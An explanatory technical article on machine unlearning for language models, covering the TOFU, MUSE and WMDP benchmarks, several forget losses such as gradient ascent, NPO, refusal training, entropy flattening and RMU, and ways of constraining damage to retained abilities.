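# Training a language model to withhold chosen answers while keeping its other abilities

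## What is the task, and why would anyone want it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a chosen part of its training data. For language models, developers usually want the model to stop giving certain answers while keeping its other abilities. Researchers increasingly formulate this as constrained optimisation, where they minimise one quantity while keeping another under a limit.

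For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, invent 200 authors and write twenty questions and answers about each. They then trained smaller models on the result. One question is about the genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, which is historical fiction. The developer picks two of the 200 authors, and unlearning should stop the model from answering the forty questions about them. The model should still answer the 3,960 questions about the other 198, along with questions about real writers and the world at large. Unlearning is an attempt to change the model itself, unlike a filter in front of the model, which could also block the forty questions, more or less.

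### Probability, loss and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of its first token given the question, times the probability of its second token given the question and the first token, and so on. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36.

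Cross-entropy loss measures error as the negative logarithm of this probability. A model that is certain of the right answer has a loss of zero, and the loss rises without limit as the probability of the right answer falls towards zero. For the three-token answer, the loss is about 1.02, or 0.34 per token. If the model gave each token a 1% chance, the loss would be about 4.6 per token.

Training lowers this number. An algorithm works out which way to move each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them) to reduce the loss on a batch of examples, moves each one slightly in that direction, and repeats. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a small, chosen set of examples. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, for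 five passes over the author questions, computing the loss only on the answers.

Before fine-tuning, the model's answers scored 0.36 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1. Afterwards they scored 0.98. The model could not have known anything about the authors before fine-tuning, but its guesses still overlapped with the reference answers because those answers repeat many words from the questions, especially the author's name. A model that scores zero on a forgotten author is therefore behaving differently from one that never learned about that author.

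### Stating the task

The *forget set* contains the questions and answers, or the texts, whose content the model should stop producing. In the example, it is the forty pairs about the two authors. The *retain set* is a collection of examples that represents everything the model should keep during training. The *original model* is the model before unlearning. The *retrained model* is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, and researchers use it as the standard for true forgetting.

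In words, then, the task is to change the original model so that it stops producing the content of the forget set and gets no worse, or only a little worse, at everything else. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, write it in this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters. The forget loss, L_forget, is what training lowers to make the model stop giving the targeted answers. Researchers disagree about how to define it, since a refusal, a wrong answer and a string of noise all count as not answering. The retain loss, L_retain, is the model's average cross-entropy on the retain set. The retain budget, ε, is the highest retain loss the developer will accept. Entesari and colleagues set it slightly above the original model's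 retain loss, at (1 + α) times that value. If the original retain loss were 0.20 and α were 0.05, the budget would be 0.21.

The formula covers less than the wording does. It represents "stops producing" only through the forget set and "everything else" only through the retain set. It leaves out a rephrased question about Carmen Montenegro, as well as any skill that the retain examples don't exercise. Experiments are needed to test whether good behaviour on the two sets carries over to the rest.

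### The retrained model as a standard

The standard predates chatbots. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) named the field and wanted systems to run "as if the data had never existed". They worked with a recommendation engine, a spam filter and two malware detectors. Their reasons included privacy and security. An attacker who slips false examples into a malware detector's training data weakens it until the detector forgets them. Their method rewrites the learning algorithm so that the model depends on its training data only through a few sums. To forget an item, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For one of the malware detectors, removing a single polluted sample took more than a day by retraining and under a second by subtraction.

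Large neural networks offer no such sums. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), nobody can cleanly identify, target and delete a specific training example in a model's parameters. Early work on unlearning in neural networks mostly tried to make image classifiers forget a whole class, such as cats or ships, until they did no better than chance on it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, believed they were the first to try unlearning on particular sequences of tokens in a language model. An image classifier chooses once among perhaps tens of classes, while their models chose among some 50,000 tokens at every step. They ran training in reverse, raising the loss on the target text, and counted a text as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced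 text it had never seen. This test takes less computation than retraining the model without the target text, and it approximates the same result because a retrained model would never have seen that text.

The invented authors are absent from Llama-2's pretraining data, so a developer can fine-tune a fresh copy on 198 of them and get a model that was provably never trained on the other two. This is out of reach for facts scattered through web-scale pretraining data. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude that the retrained model generally cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. They adopt the looser goal that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve all other content.

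Even when a retrained model exists, matching it means more than giving the same replies. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution over models as retraining would, and distinguishes this from agreement on a finite set of prompts.

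The standard also has a different kind of weakness, which Bogen and colleagues illustrate with Spiderman. If a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data and retrains the model from scratch, it may still draw something that looks like Spiderman, because such models generalise beyond the examples they saw. A model can therefore still produce content on a subject even when retraining guarantees that the removed data had no influence.

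### Three motives

The first motive was to protect personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase data about them, and many researchers read it as covering models trained on that data. Jang and colleagues recount how the chatbot Iruda gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, and in 2021 became the first AI system to face a lawsuit under the Personal Information Protection Act. People whose data is exposed this way want the model, at the least, to withhold it, but some people need more than that. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose record helped train a diagnostic model. An outsider who can tell that the record was in the training data can link the patient to the disease, even if the model never repeats a line of the record.

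The law's requirements are less clear. Bogen and colleagues stress that lawyers still dispute how Article 17 applies to models, and that a deletion request may have nothing to do with what a model outputs. So protecting personal data, which looks like the easiest motive to satisfy, may require removing the data rather than just withholding it.

Copyright holders object mainly to the model reproducing their text. Xu and colleagues note that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. A model could meet this objection by never reproducing the text verbatim, even if it still discussed a novel's plot. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) went further in *Who's Harry Potter?* and tried to make a model forget the books altogether. When asked to continue a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, the original model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while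 the altered one gave "a talking cat and a dragon".

The third motive is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible or break into a power grid. Developers already train models to refuse such questions, but attackers get around refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that an unlearned model is safer because even a successful jailbreak could not extract the knowledge. This requires leaving no usable knowledge in the model, even under attack, and is by far the hardest of the three goals to meet. Removing the knowledge can also hurt defenders, who need to understand how attacks work. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original. They also decided against unlearning chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh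 the loss of general ability.

### Does not answer, cannot be brought to answer, does not hold the fact

These demands correspond to different claims about a model, and a result that supports one of them may leave the others untouched.

The claim that a model *does not answer* describes its behavior when someone asks, so a tester can check it by asking the questions and reading the replies. Fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" whenever Carmen Montenegro comes up would be enough to make the claim true.

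The claim that a model cannot be made to answer covers every way of asking, including other wordings, other languages, jailbreaks and, for some attackers, further training. One successful attack disproves the claim, but testers can't prove it however many attacks fail, because the next one may work. They can only report which attacks they tried and how hard they tried.

The claim that a model *does not hold the fact* is about its parameters. Researchers can't look up Montenegro's genre in the network, so they rely on indirect signs, such as whether a simple classifier can predict the right answer from the model's internal activity, or whether the model relearns the fact suspiciously quickly with a little further training. Comparison with the retrained model again gives the claim a definite meaning, which is that an unlearned model should carry no more trace of the fact than a model that never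 saw it.

Researchers often sort methods into suppression, which stops a model from giving an answer, and removal, after which the model no longer holds the information. Xu and colleagues say plainly that refusal alone does not establish removal. In the running example, a model that declines to name Montenegro's genre may still assign "historical fiction" a much higher probability than "romance" when it has to choose between the two. A correct answer does not by itself show that the fact survived, either, because a model that was never trained on anything about Montenegro may guess historical fiction and be right.

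### The test beds: TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Much of the evidence in this field comes from three benchmarks published in 2024. All three are still in use. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the common benchmarks, and *ICCU* (2026) relies on two of them, TOFU and WMDP.

TOFU is the set of 200 invented authors. Its makers specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance because GPT-4, without these details, produced many novelists born around 1975 with "echoes" and "whispers" in their titles. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10%), with 40, 200 or 400 questions. Maini and colleagues test retained ability on the remaining invented authors, then on real authors, then on general facts about the world, each further from the forget set than the last. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports using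 400, 100 and 117 questions for these three sets. For each set, the testers record the probability the model assigns to the right answer, how closely the model's own answer overlaps with the reference, and how probable the right answer is compared with wrong ones. They combine the nine numbers in a harmonic mean, so one very low number pulls down the whole score. To measure forgetting, they run a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's preferences between right and wrong answers on the forget set differ from those of the retrained model.

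TOFU is a controlled experiment, and the paper acknowledges what that leaves out. It tests only whether a model can forget everything about a person, rather than a single fact. It also gives the developer the exact forget set and retain set, which a company facing a real request would have to find itself.

MUSE uses real text. One half consists of BBC news articles collected after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. In the other half, the forget set is the Harry Potter books, whose size the paper gives as 1.1 million tokens in one place and 3.3 million in another. The retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about the same books, so the model has the difficult task of forgetting the novels while retaining facts about them.

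Lee and colleagues measure forgetting in three ways. They compare the model's continuation of a passage's opening with the original, ask questions about the content, and run a membership test, which tries to tell from the model's loss whether a text was in its training data. They compare the test's outcome with that for a retrained model. This comparison can detect a model that has forgotten too much, because an abnormally high loss on one patient's record can reveal that the record was in the training data, just as a low one can. To measure retained ability, they ask questions about the retain set. They also track what happens as the forget set grows and as deletion requests arrive one after another.

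WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which specialists wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing truly dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, so the questions cover related knowledge about precursors and components of the hazardous material. Each question has four options, so as a model forgets the material, its accuracy falls towards the 25% expected from guessing. Retained ability is measured by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversation.

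When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and its MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 7.10. The forget set consisted of research papers and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub on the same subjects, and the method did not train on the test questions, so the fall in accuracy reflects more than the loss of forty memorised answers.

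WMDP has no retrained model to compare with, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. The comparison is instead with chance level, which is 25%. This is an imperfect substitute, because a model that had never read a paper on dangerous pathogens might still score higher by using ordinary biology and ruling out implausible options.

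## What should the model say instead of the answer?

A developer who wants a model to stop naming Carmen Montenegro's genre must decide what it should say instead. The model could decline to answer, name a different genre or print nonsense, and a test that only searches the reply for "historical fiction" would pass all three. The result depends largely on the choice of forget loss, the quantity that training reduces to remove the answer. Most published methods reverse the usual training update on the answer, use a weaker form of that reversal, train on a substitute answer, spread the model's probabilities more evenly or disrupt its internal activity.

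### Gradient ascent

Researchers call the method of Jang and colleagues, who raised the loss on the target text, gradient ascent. Written as a quantity to minimise, the forget loss for a question x with answer y is

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the answer. This is the ordinary cross-entropy with its sign reversed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the rationale: training on the forget set raised these probabilities, so steps in the opposite direction should roughly undo it.

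An answer with a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.105. The cross-entropy rises to 6.9 at a probability of one in a thousand, 13.8 at one in a million, and 20.7 at one in a billion. One in a thousand is low enough for most purposes, but training that maximizes cross-entropy keeps pushing the probability down because cross-entropy has no upper limit.

The strength of each step makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple classifier in which gradient ascent pushes against the right label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the label's current probability. Since 1 − p is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.999 at p = 0.001, the push is about ten times stronger on an answer that is already very unlikely than on one that is still very likely. Because the push doesn't fade as p falls, the model's outputs can drift by a constant amount at every step.

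Entesari and colleagues add a statistical objection. Cross-entropy works in ordinary training because it is an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering it forces errors down, but raising it doesn't have to cause more errors. Suppose ten answers in a forget set of forty have a loss of 20 and the other thirty have a loss of zero. The average loss is 5, which looks like thorough forgetting, yet the model still answers thirty of the questions.

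When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on 5% of the TOFU authors, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero. Its forgetting score improved briefly and then dropped too, and the model ended up writing gibberish. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) shows how much the result depends on when training ends. Its experiments made ten passes over the forget set with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. With 40 questions to forget, the right answers kept an average probability of 0.48, compared with 0.17 in the retrained model, so the model had forgotten too little. With 400 questions, and so roughly ten times as many steps, that probability and the score for everything else both fell to zero.

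### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimisation or NPO, comes from the methods that developers use to fit chatbots to human taste. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model. In unlearning the developer has a reply to discourage, namely the true answer, and often nothing to put in its place. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred half of the formula and kept the rest:

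$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, π₀. It starts at 1 and falls during training. The loss falls with it towards zero, whereas the gradient ascent loss has no lower bound. The gradient of this loss gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β), and the setting β controls how fast that weight shrinks as r falls.

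| Answer's probability relative to the original model (r) | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.02 |

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their NPO runs on TOFU. Even a β this small can damp the updates strongly, because r is computed for the whole answer, whose probability is a product over its tokens. If each token of a twenty-token answer becomes a tenth as likely, r is 10⁻²⁰ and the weight is 0.02. The weight never reaches zero, so NPO slows down without stopping. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 throughout and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

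Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In practice, NPO with a retain loss gave reasonable results when used to forget half or more of the TOFU authors, while earlier methods did poorly with a tenth.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to using the original model as the reference. They argue that it spreads the effort badly between easy and hard items and that the damping does little early in training. The formula supports the second objection, because r equals 1 for every answer at the first step, so every answer gets the full push regardless of how well the original model had learned it.

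Their replacement, SimNPO, drops the original model and divides by the length of the answer. The formula that Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, give for it can be rearranged as

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\alpha} g^{\beta}\right)$$

where g is the typical probability of a token in the answer (the geometric mean) and α is an adjustable margin. With α at zero, this is the NPO loss with g in the place of r. Take β = 0.7. An answer whose typical token has a probability of 0.9 starts with a weight of 0.96, and one whose typical token has a probability of 0.01 starts with 0.08, leaving aside the division by length. SimNPO thus spends little effort on answers the model hardly knew.

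It may also have too little effect on the others. In the TOFU runs of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, SimNPO left the right answers with an average probability of about 0.85, while NPO lowered it to between 0.47 and 0.21, depending on the size of the forget set. On the Harry Potter books, SimNPO did better than NPO. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues were comparing both with their own proposed method and ran them at the default settings of a shared toolkit, so SimNPO's poor TOFU result may be due more to those settings than to the loss.

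NPO and SimNPO make one reply less likely without giving the model a target reply to use instead, and no setting fixes this weakness. *Distribution Preference Optimization* gives examples of replies from a model trained with NPO. When asked which language an invented author writes in (English), the model replied that she prefers English but has also written in Korean, her native language. When asked what award another author had won, it produced a string of "hopefully" and "nor". The paper promotes a rival method, but its examples show that a single model trained with NPO can leak one answer and produce nonsense in place of another.

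### Refusals and other replacement answers

The obvious way to supply a target is to write one. The developer replaces each answer in the forget set with a substitute ỹ, such as "I don't know", and trains on it in the usual way:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

This loss cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when the model is certain to give the substitute. The replies are fluent because the model is learning ordinary sentences. In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on models that take images as well as text. They invented 1,000 people, each with a generated face and details such as a birthplace and salary. They taught the models these facts, then trained them to withhold the facts about some of the people. For their own method, they drew from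 1,000 differently worded refusals, because a model that repeatedly sees the same refusal may degenerate.

A model trained to refuse some questions may also refuse others that it should answer. When Zeng and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision to refuse questions about 10% of the people, its score on simple questions about what a picture shows, such as whether the person is wearing earrings, fell from 7.6 to 4.5 out of 10. The score fell about as far for people whose facts the model was supposed to keep. The damage also depended on how much of the model the training could change. In a run with 5% of the people, training only small add-on matrices (LoRA) and leaving the original parameters unchanged lowered word overlap with the correct answers from 0.76 to 0.73 on written facts the model was supposed to keep. Training all the parameters lowered it to 0.03.

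Their own method trains two updates separately, one on refusals and one on a few facts to keep. It then deletes the parts of the refusal update that oppose the other update and are much larger than it. In the 10% experiment this raised the picture score from 4.5 to 6.6, but it also weakened the forgetting. The model scored 6.8 out of 10 on reworded questions about written facts it should have withheld, compared with 6.0 after plain refusal training and 8.9 before any unlearning.

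The formula contains no term for the true answer, so a model can learn to open with "I don't know" while "historical fiction" remains its best guess. Entesari and colleagues report results consistent with this. One method they tested was DPO with refusals as the preferred replies. When they applied it to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a language model that read the replies rated the forgetting 9.5 out of 10. On a second measure, which also accounts for how probable the right answer remains, the Llama model scored 0.60, below the retrained model's 0.69.

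The same loss can also train the model to give a plausible falsehood. Eldan and Russinovich did this with Harry Potter, replacing the books' continuations with generic ones. Someone must then write a believable alternative for every item, which often takes knowledge of the subject. *Distribution Preference Optimization* avoids this by working on next-token probabilities. It builds a preferred set of probabilities by lowering the scores of the model's most confident tokens, and trains the model towards it. The resulting model's reply about the author who writes in English was that her newest works are in Chinese, "unlike her earlier works written in English". The paper counts this as successful forgetting, although the reply contains the true answer.

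### Flattening the probabilities

A developer can also aim for uncertainty itself. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution is zero when the model is certain of one token, and it reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size that recent Llama models use, the maximum is 11.76 nats. So a forget loss that raises entropy on the forget set has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent.

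Entesari and colleagues see two drawbacks in the usual way of doing this, which is to train the model towards equal probabilities. The push becomes very weak as the model approaches that state, and the calculation is costly and numerically delicate with a large vocabulary. They work instead on the logits, the raw scores that the model computes for each token before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Their loss is the squared gap between the highest score and the average score, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

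$$\left(\max_k z_k - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} z_k\right)^2$$

The squared-gap loss is zero only when all the scores are equal. If the highest score is a small amount m above the average, training towards equal probabilities pushes it down with a strength of about m/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The squared-gap loss pushes it down with a strength of about 2m, which is roughly 256,000 times stronger when the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens.

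Entesari and colleagues prove that the gap also limits the model's confidence. With the same vocabulary, the most likely token can have a probability of up to 96% when the gap is 15, 15% when it is 10, and about 0.1% when it is 5. Reducing the gap to 5 therefore makes every token, right or wrong, very unlikely at that point in the text.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues start from the opposite complaint. To them the trouble with ordinary entropy training is that it keeps pushing on tokens that are already uncertain enough, and so disturbs parameters that kept knowledge also relies on. Their clamped entropy loss switches itself off:

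$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\; \tau \log V - H_t\right)$$

N is the number of tokens in the forget text, H_t is the entropy at token t, and τ is the fraction of the maximum entropy that counts as forgotten. With τ set to 0.7 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the threshold is 0.7 × 11.76, or 8.23, which is the entropy of an even spread over about 3,760 tokens. A token with an entropy of 0.5 adds 7.73 to the sum, and one with an entropy of 8.0 adds 0.23, so training raises the entropy of both. A token at or above 8.23 adds nothing and has zero gradient unless its entropy falls below the threshold again.

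The threshold applies to how widely the model spreads probability, not to how much it gives the right answer. A model could put about 35% on the right token, spread the other 65% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and still reach an entropy of 8.23. The loss would then be zero, even though the right token was by far the likeliest. This doesn't seem to happen much in practice, since right answers on TOFU ended up with an average probability between 0.002 and 0.015. But the clamped loss doesn't guarantee a ceiling on the right token's probability, as the logit gap does.

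Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested their choice of forget loss by swapping others into their training procedure on the Harry Potter books. Their combined score for forgetting and keeping runs from 0 to 1.

| Forget loss | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Clamped entropy, τ = 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Entropy without the clamp | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.01 |
| Logit gap | 0.00 |

NPO failed because the model could still reproduce the books almost word for word. Gradient ascent and the logit gap erased nearly all the knowledge the model was meant to keep. But these results come from single runs in a procedure designed around the clamped loss. In Entesari and colleagues' own procedure, the logit gap scored 0.60 on the same books. The gain from the clamp itself is small. On a TOFU task, varying τ between 0.1 and 1.0 changed the combined score by at most 0.045, and a τ of 0.1 requires no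 more uncertainty than a choice among three or four equally likely tokens.

Both flattening losses apply to every token of the answer, including the ones that only make the sentence grammatical. A model that had never seen Carmen Montenegro's name would be uncertain about her genre, but it would still predict a sensible opening such as "Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in". Flattening makes the model uncertain about those words too, which probably explains why models trained this way often stop writing sentences when someone asks about the forget set.

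### Disturbing the internal activations

Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, left the output probabilities alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. Their method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations at one chosen layer:

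$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \right\rVert^2$$

Here h_θ(t) is the list of activations for token t, u is a random direction fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along that direction the activations should go. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. The forget loss reaches its minimum of zero when every token of the forget text produces the same random pattern of activations. The effect on the model's internal knowledge is a separate question from the effect on its output.

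RMU's formula doesn't specify a reply, so what the model says is a side effect and varies a great deal. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues asked their models whom the police arrested for the murders in the Harry Potter story, according to the Riddles' cook. The answer is Frank Bryce, but the RMU model said "Dobby". On a TOFU question, another RMU model repeated the memorised answer in full. On a set of questions about private data, RMU cut the word overlap on answers the model should have kept from 0.70 to 0.08, and most of its replies there were incoherent. Results also depend on the model's size. In Entesari and colleagues' tests on TOFU, which used a language model to grade the replies, RMU scored 6.0 out of 10 for forgetting on a three-billion-parameter Llama and 9.9 on an eight-billion-parameter one.

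### What a user would see

Entesari and colleagues had the same grader score each method for forgetting, for kept knowledge and for fluency, all out of 10. The results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama, after unlearning 10% of the TOFU authors, were these:

| Model | Forgetting | Kept knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Retrained without the authors | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
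| Gradient ascent plus a retain loss | 10.0 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| NPO | 8.3 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| SimNPO | 4.6 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| DPO with refusals | 9.5 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| RMU | 9.9 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Logit gap | 10.0 | 9.3 | 7.7 |

The methods with the highest scores for forgetting have the lowest fluency. The gradient ascent model got its perfect score by printing nothing when asked about the forgotten authors. Refusal training kept the model fluent but hurt its answers to questions it should have gone on answering. Entesari and colleagues call the low fluency of their own method an artefact of successful forgetting, and they report that fluency elsewhere was unaffected. But the retrained model, which was never trained on these authors, scored 9.8 for fluency and only 7.5 for forgetting, because its guesses are fluent and sometimes right. By that standard, training has gone too far if the model loses its fluency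 when asked about a forgotten author.

A test that counts only leaked answers will not detect that a model has stopped giving meaningful ones. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* ("If you delete the chat history, has the model really forgotten?"; 王, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes what happened when Zeng and colleagues tried an existing unlearning method. When they asked the model which city a certain person lived in, it repeated a single word over and over. It gave the same word when they showed it a picture and asked about the person's hair colour. Zenglin Shi, who leads the group, pointed out that a model that can barely express itself might earn a very good score for forgetting.

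In a paper that the European Conference on Computer Vision accepted in 2026, Zeng and colleagues report that two methods based on gradient ascent scored almost zero out of 10 for remembering the private facts about 5% of the people, while their own method scored around 5. The gradient ascent models forgot far more, but they were broken, so the group added a Meaningful Score to measure the quality of replies. A language model rates from 0 to 10 whether a reply is coherent and whether it addresses the question. The score ignores whether the reply is true, and a clear refusal earns 9 or 10. The gradient ascent methods stayed below 3 in every experiment, while the original models scored about 7.9. Five human experts also rated replies from some of the methods, and their ratings agreed closely with the automatic ones.

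The score catches gibberish but not a model that gives fluent, useless replies to every question. One method in the same comparison merged two updates, one trained for forgetting and one for keeping. When the method was used to make Qwen2.5-VL forget 5% of the people, the model scored 7.9 for meaning, as high as before unlearning, but 0.03 out of 10 for describing what was in a picture. A developer needs to check at least whether the answer is gone, whether the reply makes sense, and whether other questions still get correct answers.

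### A refusal or a plausible wrong answer?

A refusal doesn't mislead the user about the gap, but it can reveal what was removed. If a model answers questions about 198 authors and refuses to discuss two, anyone who tries all 200 names learns which two were removed. A person who asked a company to erase their data may have wanted to keep that private. Gibberish and silence stand out even more. A wrong answer doesn't reveal the removal if it resembles the model's guesses about people it has no information about. A model retrained without the data would also usually give such an answer, so anyone who takes retraining as the standard has a reason to prefer it.

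Wrong answers are risky because people believe them. A made-up genre for an invented novelist harms nobody, but a made-up home address may belong to a real family, and a made-up safety limit could injure someone. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use a similar argument to defend their own model, which sometimes answers questions about the forget set with meaningless tokens. They say an obviously empty reply can be better than a convincing false one when the material is private, copyrighted or hazardous. They suggest replacing such output with a standard "I don't know" before the user sees it. That would work, but it relies on a filter outside the model, and anyone who runs the model without the filter still gets the nonsense and can tell which subjects it was trained to withhold.

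A wrong answer can still reveal the right one. One TOFU question asks the gender of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who is male. A model that reliably says "female" reveals this to anyone who knows it was trained to avoid the correct answer. Any question with few possible answers has a weaker form of the same problem, because a method that pushes the right answer far below its chance level makes its absence noticeable.

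For personal data, a refusal seems the better choice if the model also refuses when asked about people who were never in its training data. A refusal reveals that something was removed only where the model would otherwise have guessed. If the model normally replies "I don't know" about any obscure person, giving that reply about the two removed authors doesn't single them out, and nobody is misled. Refusal training on the forget set alone doesn't produce such a model. The developer would also have to train it to decline questions about people who were never in its data, without teaching it to decline questions that it can answer.

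## How is the demand to keep everything else written down?

A forget loss alone doesn't measure whether the model keeps its other abilities, so training can lower it through changes that also ruin the answers about the other 198 authors. The developer therefore adds a second demand, usually through the retain loss. The retain loss can be added as a penalty, kept below a ceiling, held at a fixed value or minimised, and the developer has to pick a different setting in each case.

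### A weight on the retain loss

The common approach is a weighted sum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The developer picks w, which sets how much the retain loss can rise in exchange for a given fall in the forget loss. With w = 1, the retain loss can rise by almost 1 if the forget loss falls by 1. A higher w protects the retain set better but allows less forgetting.

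Whether w = 1 is a good choice depends on the scale of the forget loss, which varies enormously between methods. Narrowing the logit gap from 15 to 14 lowers the squared-gap loss by 29. At w = 1, the sum would still improve if the retain loss rose from 0.2 to 29, although a model that guesses evenly among 128,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.76. The NPO loss can fall by at most 1.4 with β = 1 and 13.9 with β = 0.1, so changing β also changes the effect of a given w. The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, so for any w, lowering it further can outweigh severe damage on the retain set, even long after the model has lost the answers.

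In *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that such a weight "has no meaning on its own". It is also hard to tune, because the result can jump as the weight changes. They trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They grant that a finer search might have found a weight that hit the target. In a second experiment, searching for a weight that would set half of a network's parameters to zero took seven full training runs.

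Entesari and colleagues raise a different objection to the weighted sum. The developer only wants the retain loss not to rise, and it is already low when unlearning begins because the original model learned the retain examples. Minimizing a weighted sum keeps pushing it lower, which they argue overfits the model to the retain set and interferes with forgetting.

### A budget for the retain loss

Their alternative is to minimise the forget loss while capping the retain loss at (1 + α) times its original value. The developer picks α, the fraction by which the retain loss may rise. The original model meets this cap for any α above zero, so training starts within the cap and only has to stay there. While the retain loss is below the cap, training can concentrate on forgetting.

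Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, adopted a constrained formulation to address the opposite problem, too little forgetting. Methods that treat forgetting and retention as equally important guarantee only a Pareto-optimal result, where neither loss can fall without the other rising, and a model that has forgotten almost nothing can meet that standard.

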